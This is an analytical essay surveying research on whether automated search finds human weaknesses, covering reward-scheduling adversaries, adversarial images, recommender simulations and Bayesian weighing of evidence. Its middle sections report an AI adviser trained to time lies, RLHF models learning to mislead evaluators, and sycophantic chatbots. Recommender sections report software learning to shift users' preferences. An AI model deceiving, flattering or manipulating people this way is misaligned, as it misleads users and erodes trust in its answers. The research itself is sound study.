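In the squares game, each of 157 people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and a smiley face meant a one-cent reward. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, so it couldn't steer people by giving the target square more. The team worked out the adversary's tactics by watching it play against the simulated person. It began by rewarding the target square steadily. Once the player had settled there, it rewarded that square only now and then, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it. Some simulated players would try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary put a reward behind the other square on the turn when they went back.

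Skinner's followers had long trained animals by rewarding an action every time and later only sometimes. Hiding the other square's rewards also relies on a known weakness, which is that people who give up on an option don't find out that it has improved. Researchers call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. Dezfouli and colleagues left the comparison with known biases to future research.

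The exact timing, however, was specific to people. The adversary trained on human data drew a standard learning algorithm to the target only 55% of the time, and one trained to beat that algorithm drew the simulated people to the target 58% of the time. Each did far better against the kind of player it had trained on. The search had therefore adapted known principles to human habits in more detail than a textbook would provide.

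In the rare-shape game, people had to press a key on 90% of 350 turns and hold back on the rest. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people had been making more mistakes. It didn't put them all there, probably because a cluster would have made people more alert. Psychologists have known since they studied radar operators in the 1940s that attention lapses in long, dull tasks, and one of them could have written a similar schedule by hand. The adversary caused 23% more errors than random timing, but without a hand-written schedule for comparison, we can't tell how much of that increase required a search.

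In each of the investment game's ten rounds, a person receives 20 units and decides how many to give to a partner. The experimenter triples the gift, and the partner decides how much to return. When the team trained the adversary to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. This is the confidence trick, in which a swindler lets the victim win a little before taking the rest. A second adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, also built trust early but then shared the proceeds. If someone gave it 10 units, it would return about a third of the resulting 30, leaving each player with about 20 for the round.

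### A hunch that did as well as the search

People have also tried to solve the squares game by hand. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) made it a competition for researchers, with 100 choices and 25 rewards for each square. There are about 6 × 10^46 ways to place the rewards in advance. In simulations where the player followed a standard learning model, a common-sense schedule, with the target's rewards first and the other square's last, drew 55% of choices to the target. A schedule optimized for that player reached 64%, and a neural network that adapted to the player's choices reached 70%. When these two were optimized for the wrong model of the player, they reached 53% and 52%, worse than the common-sense schedule.

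*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry based on a hunch that people like regularity. At first, every second choice of the target paid out, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the player tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. Real players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. Although the two figures come from separate experiments, nothing in them suggests that the automated search beat the best human attempt.

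The hand-written algorithm also placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was committed to the target. The competition's original deadline was in October 2019, a year before Dezfouli and colleagues published, so people and software probably found this tactic independently, which makes it a good example of rediscovery.

The competition's organizers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), concluded instead in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that quantitative models worked better than psychological principles. According to Technion UK (2025), the best schedule came from a model called CATIE, which combines several human tendencies, including inertia and exploration. Yet Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their hand-written algorithm, which adapted to each player, beat every other entry and outperformed the leading fixed schedule by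 about five percentage points. Both conclusions can be right if the organizers were comparing only schedules fixed in advance.

### New paradoxes of choice

The strongest evidence of a search finding a new form comes from economics. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, had software look for choices that contradict expected utility theory, the standard account of rational decisions under risk. The best-known contradiction is the Allais paradox of 1953, which involves two decisions:

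- $1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first decision and the chance of $5 million in the second. Let u(x) be the value a person puts on winning x million dollars, with u(0) = 0. The first choice implies u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), which simplifies to 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5). The second implies 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1), so no set of values can satisfy both.

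Allais thought of this example himself. Mullainathan and Rambachan instead trained a neural network to predict people's choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of lotteries. A second program then searched for sets of lotteries on which the network's predictions would contradict the theory, while a third tried to find values that reconciled them. The search recovered the Allais paradox and other known examples. It also found several kinds that, to the researchers' knowledge, were not in the literature. In a first test with real money, new participants contradicted the theory on these examples about as often as people do on the established ones.

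Economists had been constructing such examples for seventy years without finding these, which is better evidence that they are new than it would be in a neglected field. But the examples rely on the fact that a rise in probability from 1% to 10% feels larger than one from 41% to 50%, which psychologists had described by 1992, so the search found new ways to trigger a known weakness. A salesperson could conceivably use them to reverse a customer's choice by rewording the odds, but a choice that contradicts a theory isn't necessarily one the customer regrets.

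### Image changes that look like noise

A program can make image-recognition software mislabel a photograph by slightly adjusting each pixel in whichever direction makes a wrong label more likely. A network may then label an elephant as a clock with high confidence, even though the adjustments look like faint noise to a person.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether image changes designed to fool neural networks also influence people. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered to make networks misclassify it as a different object. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be altered so that networks were more likely to classify it as a cat, and the other as a truck. People could look for as long as they liked before choosing which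 version looked more like a cat.

With the smallest change, at most 2 steps on a 256-step brightness scale, people's choices matched the networks' 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choices of a separate network that was not used to make the changes matched 85.3% of the time. Averaged over changes of 2 to 16 steps, people's choices matched about six percentage points more often than chance. People gave different answers about the same pair of pictures when the question changed from one object to the other, so they weren't just picking the clearer one.

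Earlier work gives reason for caution about such agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, re-examined a study in which about 90% of participants seemed to agree with a network about meaningless-looking images. The study's scoring method would have counted 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing. On average, the actual participants chose the network's label for only about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance.

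Dujmović and colleagues then varied the answers people could choose from. The network classified one image, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. When the wrong answers were random, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of such images. When the wrong answers also suited the image, such as a lighter or a table lamp for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For images resembling television static, agreement was at chance. The images were mostly abstract patterns, while the later study used slightly altered photographs, so these results don't refute it. They do show that an experimenter's choice of images and answers can produce strong or negligible agreement.

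The effect on people also depends on the network that guides the search. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small changes to images hardly affected people when designed with ordinary networks, but strongly disrupted what people saw when designed with networks trained to resist such changes. As in the squares game, a better model of the target makes the search more effective. But a change that makes people see another object may do so by adding parts of that object to the picture, as an illustrator could.

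The faintest changes are the best candidate here for a weakness that people didn't know about, because a thumbnail designer's familiar rules would never have produced them. But they shifted answers to a forced choice about omelettes by only a few percentage points, which doesn't show that they could hold someone's attention. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether similar changes could make a politician's face look more trustworthy.

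### An adviser that learned when to lie

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) gave 25 teams of three students an AI adviser for a 25-round trivia game. In each round, the students answered a question alone, then discussed it and divided points among themselves and the adviser. The team's score was the number of points it had given to those with the right answer, so it did best by knowing whom to trust.

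For ten rounds the adviser was right 75% of the time. In the remaining 15 it tried to lower the team's score, using a model of how people's trust changes after right and wrong answers. The model came from psychological theory for 12 of the teams and was a neural network trained on earlier teams' behavior for the other 13. Scores fell significantly with the neural network, but not with the theory-based model (p = 0.12). The difference between the two was also significant.

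The software learned only when to lie, because the researchers had already written the rule for how the adviser would do it. If the most accurate team member was wrong, the adviser would back that person's answer. Earning trust before betraying it and agreeing with someone respected are both old techniques of deception. The experiment compared the lying adviser with one that was right 75% of the time, not with one that made as many mistakes as the liar but at random. Some of the damage may therefore have come from the bad advice itself rather than its timing.

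### Flattery learned from approval

Chatbot developers run a much larger search when they train models on human approval. People compare or rate answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The chatbot then generates answers and learns to favor the kinds that the second model scores highly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested what happens when that score is imperfect. Models trained on it learned to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong. The team then trained models with a perfect score, which rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the increase in wrong answers that evaluators accepted was far smaller than with the imperfect score. On the question task, these models' explanations were so unconvincing that many evaluators said they were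 unsure. This is good evidence that the first models learned to mislead people because of what their training rewarded.

Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, can arise in the same way, without anyone instructing an AI assistant to flatter. In 2023, researchers led by a team at Anthropic found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

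In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because it praised users excessively and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the new version was slightly off, but A/B tests had suggested that users liked it. OpenAI released it anyway, so people made the final choice, using a measure that flattery could raise.

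People knew about the human weakness for flattery long before chatbots existed. Around AD 100 Plutarch wrote an essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend, which describes both the technique and its effect. Chatbots did not discover it independently, because they learn to write from human texts that contain a great deal of flattery. Training on approval selected this existing technique and made it more frequent, much as Netflix's tests selected expressive faces from designers' work.

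### Why short games are a poor guide to feeds

The participants in these games had little reason to watch for manipulation. Dezfouli and colleagues paid them 40 cents, plus a cent for each reward in the squares game. With Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' algorithm, people who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average and the others collected 24.6, so the bias cost the second group about three cents each. Someone who loses an evening to a feed has more reason to notice and to change their habits.

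The squares game also required people to pick one of two squares on each of a fixed number of turns, whereas a feed has to hold someone who can close the app at any moment. These games were also too short for people to tire of a technique, warn their friends or learn to resist it. In Musaffar and colleagues' experiment, teams gave the adviser's answers fewer points as its failures accumulated, even within a single session.

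Effects on choices often shrink outside the laboratory. The pattern algorithm had a standardized effect of 1.16. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a review of many published "nudges", subtle changes meant to influence decisions, in which the average effect was only 0.04 after correction for unpublished failures. That average covers very different interventions, but it is a reason not to expect laboratory effects to stay the same size elsewhere.

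People also differ in how easily a program can steer them. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, analysed adversarial rewards in a two-choice game and a game of pressing or holding back. In the study, 36% of people resisted, and people's behaviour beforehand partly predicted who would. Even when people choose the target square 70% of the time on average, the adversary may therefore have barely affected a large group of them.

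The adversary in the squares game decided directly when people won, but a recommender can't decide how funny a video will be, so it has less control in that respect. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who worked on Veerabadran and colleagues' image study, describes losing two hours to a Twitter feed that only rearranged existing posts, and expresses more concern about systems that could generate video, sound and text for one particular person.

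In other respects, laboratory results may understate what a live system could find. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary drew simulated people to the target 76.4% of the time but real people only 70%. This is possibly because it pushed people into situations that were rare in the original data, where the simulation was less accurate. The team suggests collecting people's responses to the adversary, retraining the simulation on them and repeating. Live recommenders already do something similar, over months and with millions of users.

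## What recommenders can show about automated search

Recommenders are the largest automated searches yet aimed at human attention, and several writers treat them as an early warning about more capable AI. They argue that fairly simple software already holds people's attention for hours by reordering posts that other people wrote, so stronger software, which could also write the posts, should find more harmful ways to hold it.

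### The argument and the people who make it

Sohl-Dickstein had lost two hours to Twitter, whose feed he said was run by "a dead stupid ML algorithm". He expected to stand no chance against media generated for one particular brain.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in a statement to the US Senate that recommenders gradually change people's preferences and personalities to make them more predictable consumers of content. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) argues that an algorithm that maximizes clicks can do better by making its users easier to predict, and that it learns to push them towards political extremes because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Russell then asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. According to Computing's *Social media*, he said in the BBC's Reith Lectures that recommender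 algorithms were already better than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

Some writers on AI safety forums compare the mind to badly written software. They argue that evolution patched the brain together, so it probably has flaws that nobody has listed. A system that records billions of hours of behaviour and keeps trying things could find them.

Holding people's attention, changing what they want and finding weaknesses that nobody knew about are separate achievements, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others. The argument from recommenders is most convincing as a claim about the least that a more capable system could do. Twitter's ranking kept a machine-learning researcher scrolling for two hours even though it could not write a post, so a system with the same abilities and several more should be able to do at least that.

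### Objections to the starting point

The ranking may account for only part of those two hours. When the Indian video service in Kalra's experiment replaced ranked posts with random ones, people still spent 65% as long on it. At that proportion, Sohl-Dickstein's session would have lasted 78 minutes instead of 120 without ranking. One service's average is weak evidence about one person on another service, but it does show that an endless supply of human-made posts holds people's attention quite well even without ranking.

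Supporters also disagree about whether recommenders are weak. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon describe the effort to raise engagement as one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world, with thousands of engineers and a significant share of global computing power behind it. If they are right, recommenders are less useful as a minimum for what automated search can find, because companies have already done much of the search that money can buy. Vendrov and Nixon later added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was quite weak and speculative.

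A simpler explanation than Russell's is that recommenders mostly succeed by showing people what they already like. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post, says that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences, but that current ones probably don't. Making someone more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would probably be undetectable in the noise or tiny compared with the gain from matching existing tastes. The post also distinguishes changing preferences from supplying information. Someone who discovers a good YouTube channel will click on its later videos even though their preferences haven't changed.

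A commenter in the forum discussion *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* suggests choosing between the explanations by asking whether training would still produce a recommender that showed extreme political videos if those videos had no effect on how predictable their viewers were. The commenter guesses that it would, because such videos also get immediate clicks. If so, a feed full of extreme videos is not evidence that the software has learned to change its viewers.

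### What selection can do with a large pool

A recommender can return only items in its pool, but a large enough pool contains extreme items even if nobody tried to invent them.

Suppose that the appeal of videos follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best of n randomly drawn videos will on average lie this many standard deviations above the mean:

E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

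where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of videos below x. The expression inside the integral weights each score x by how likely it is that one video reaches it and the other n − 1 fall short. The last column of the table uses invented figures, a mean of 30 seconds' viewing and a standard deviation of 10.

| Videos in the pool | Best video's average lead, in standard deviations | Viewing time of the best video |
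|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 50 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 62 seconds |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 79 seconds |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 91 seconds |

The best of a million videos would stand out much more than the best of 25 headlines, even if the platform choosing the videos and the Upworthy editor choosing the headlines had equally ordinary material and equally good judgment. When a feed seems uncannily compelling, the size of the pool may explain much of the effect.

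The table assumes that the recommender has an exact measure of each video's appeal, but a real one has to predict it. If predicted and true appeal both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the video with the highest prediction has an average true lead of r × E(n). With r = 0.3, the top choice from a million videos has an average lead of only about 1.5 standard deviations, less than perfect predictions would give with 25 videos.

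Real predictions are far from perfect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reports that people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. It attributes this to people being hard to predict. These rates can't be converted into a value of r, but they suggest that predictions could improve. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the top video's lead without adding any videos to the pool. This supports the argument about stronger AI, since a better predictor could hold people longer using only what human creators have already made.

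The bell curve may also understate the extremes. According to the same essay, the most viewed video on a TikTok account is on average 64 times as popular as the account's median video. Luck and sharing explain some of that gap, but if appeal is even partly as lopsided as views, the best item in a large pool would be further ahead than the table suggests.

A search becomes much more powerful when new candidates build on earlier winners, as they do when creators copy a hit. Suppose each round contains 25 videos, and copies of a round's winner keep, on average, half of its lead over that round's mean while varying as much as the originals did. The mean then rises by about one standard deviation a round. By the fifth round, after 125 videos in total, the best one is nearly six standard deviations above the original mean, about as far as the best of a billion originals would be. Real progress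 would slow as good ideas and viewers' free time ran out, but the example shows why software that generates and revises its own candidates could search far more effectively than a ranking system with a pool of any size.

### Simulated users who can be changed

Three teams have used simulations to examine Russell's claim that a recommender could learn to change its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), the recommender was a small neural network that predicted which type of news article a user would click on. Seeing an article at the top of the page made a simulated user more interested in that type. Users also became more likely to come back if they liked the top article and less likely if they didn't.

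The network was trained only to predict the next click, so nothing in its training rewarded it for changing users. The team then added an outer layer of selection. Twenty networks ran in parallel, and after every ten steps the system replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, slightly varying the copies' settings. Networks that had made their users easier to predict could score higher and be copied. With selection added, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in networks with more than 60% accuracy, so a more capable predictor was more likely to benefit from changing its users.

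Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy: moving the networks between separate groups of users so that no network could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple test problems but not in the news simulation.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues represented each simulated user's tastes as a direction on a circle. Users drifted towards tastes that the feed made easier to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to serve. The team compared a short-sighted recommender that maximized the next response with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole sequence.

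| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same items under users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, from items that users would originally have valued at about nothing. A penalty for moving people away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, removed most of the problem but left engagement 8% below the short-sighted system's. The short-sighted system also shifted people's tastes, though less.

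Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, had a learning program recommend 30 posts per user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user clicked 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Seeing a right-wing post made such a user more likely to click left-wing posts afterwards.

Showing this user only left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose that ten right-wing posts were enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts to 75%, the highest possible in the simulation. Showing those ten posts and then 20 left-wing ones would get 16 clicks on average, one from the first ten posts and 15 from the next 20. The program learned this kind of strategy. It first identified which side a user was on, then showed mostly posts from the opposing side, and in the second half of the sequence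 showed mostly posts the user agreed with. It didn't use this strategy on centrists, who couldn't be polarized in the simulation.

However, manipulation earned little more than a crude method that recommended at random for ten turns and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The program still kept settling on manipulation when the researchers retrained it. On a real service, where behaviour is much noisier, such a small gain might be too hard to detect.

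### Whether live services meet the assumptions

In all three simulations, the researchers wrote the weakness into the simulated users. Krueger and colleagues state that users change "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-term system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Kasirzadeh and Evans took their rule from published research on how people react to opposing political views. A search in such a simulation can find a way to exploit a weakness the designers put there, but it can't show that real people have one that nobody knew about.

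The results show that software can learn to manipulate people without being instructed to, if certain conditions hold. Its recommendations must change what people later want, those changes must make people easier to keep engaged, and the training must reward delayed effects. The benefit must also be large enough to distinguish from ordinary variation.

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, almost every social media recommender mainly predicts engagement from moment to moment, because companies have no good way to connect one recommendation with a user's loyalty months later. But in 2022 Carroll and colleagues described growing use of reinforcement learning for long-term engagement, including work at YouTube and Meta. A company also adds an outer layer of selection when it compares two recommenders for two months, as Netflix did, and keeps the one with more viewing. This selection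 is probably much weaker than in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, because the company compares far fewer versions.

Less evidence supports the assumption that feeds readily change people. Williams's *Scapegoating the Algorithm* reviews the Facebook and Instagram experiments from the 2020 election. Switching users to a chronological feed, removing reshared posts and reducing posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Liu et al. manipulated more than 130,000 YouTube recommendations and found limited effects on people's policy views.

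These experiments count against a strong version of Russell's claim. But they lasted at most a few months, and Williams notes that Meta had already changed its services in response to earlier concerns. Political loyalties are also harder to shift than most tastes, so a feed might lead someone to enjoy videos of arguments even if it can't change their vote.

Newer simulations have more elaborate users, but people still decide how those users change. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), language models play users who remember past choices and periodically revise their tastes. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) trains its recommender on simulated users built from old records because feedback from real users is expensive. According to *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), simulated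 users based on language models generally give realistic short-term responses but fail to capture fatigue, emotion and shifting preferences. A strategy that works on simulated users over 30 recommendations could therefore fail if real people grow tired of it and leave.

### How much the evidence should change our minds

We can work out how strongly an observation supports the idea that automated search readily finds unknown weaknesses. Bayes' rule gives

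odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the observation if the idea is true ÷ probability if it is false).

All the probabilities in the table are invented for illustration. The last two columns show how strongly someone would end up believing the idea if they started at 50% or 20%.

| Observation | Probability if true | Probability if false | Odds multiplied by | From 50% | From 20% |
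|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders spread outrage | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 21% |
| Researchers confirm a novel exploit | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% | 71% |
| A thorough investigation finds no novel exploit | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 42% | 15% |

The fact that recommenders spread outrage barely changes the odds, because we would expect it either way. Newspaper editors knew that conflict sold, and people post plenty of angry material for a recommender to select. Crooked Timber's *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024) uses a thought experiment to make a related point. It argues that people's beliefs would plausibly be similarly polarized if Facebook and Twitter had not adopted engagement algorithms after about 2012, because people look for support for what they already want to believe. Polarized beliefs aren't the same as outrage, but in both cases the demand exists without a clever search.

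Finding outrage on ten platforms wouldn't help much either. If the ten observations were independent, multiplying the odds by 1.06 for each one would raise a 50% belief to about 63%. But the platforms serve people with the same human tastes, run similar software and carry many of the same posts, so most of the later observations add almost nothing.

A confirmed novel exploit would be much more informative, although even a powerful search might not find one if its pool contained nothing suitable. The strength of this evidence also depends on how carefully researchers look for prior art. If careless researchers would mistake an old trick for a new one 15% of the time instead of 3%, the same announcement would only double the odds.

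No candidate from a live feed has qualified so far. This is weaker evidence against the idea than the result in the table's last row would be, because outsiders have not been able to examine the platforms' logs thoroughly. The new lottery paradoxes that software found in the laboratory are better evidence for it, though they rely on a known weakness and don't hold attention.

The odds in the table concern unknown weaknesses, but those aren't the only reason to worry about stronger AI. A system that predicts people better and writes its own material could hold their attention longer with the old techniques of flattery, suspense and conflict.

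### Whether rediscovery also counts

A proponent of the argument from recommenders could reply that finding old tricks is still impressive. If software with no built-in knowledge of psychology finds techniques that took editors decades to learn, its search evidently works, and there is no reason to expect it to stop at what people already know.

The first part of this reply has some support. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that recommenders use very little human knowledge of what makes a good recommendation and mainly look for patterns in behaviour. It gives the example of Netflix, which in 2006 released 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for the best improvement to its recommender. Contestants had great success with matrix factorization, which used only the ratings. With enough ratings, the method recovers film genres without any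 descriptions of the films, although it can't name the genres.

But the method could find genres such as the western only because people had already made the films. The same essay describes online advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. Probably no programmer decided that disgust would sell, and the software may have learned that a few curious people click on such pictures. Advertisers supplied the pictures, though, and fairground showmen charged people to look at repulsive things long before online advertising existed.

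Software deserves more credit for a technique that was harder to reach from the candidates it had. If one post in a hundred is an angry rant and people read rants for longer, a program that sorts posts by average reading time will move the rants to the top. That takes almost no search ability, so a recommender's success with outrage is a poor guide to what a stronger system could invent. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary deserves more credit for placing rewards on options that players had stopped choosing, because nobody gave it a set of finished schedules to choose from. The program that recovered the Allais paradox before finding new ones is a better model still, because its success with a known example gave researchers a reason to trust its later findings.

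Researchers could run a similar check on attention. They could train a text generator on material with every example and description of one known technique removed, such as the cliffhanger, and then reward it for stories that bring readers back the next day. If cliffhangers reappeared, the generator would have found them without copying. Removing every cliffhanger might be impossible because they are so common in fiction. A rarer technique would make a cleaner test. Removing angry posts from a live platform and waiting for them to return would not test the same thing, because the creators who brought them back would already know that anger attracts attention.
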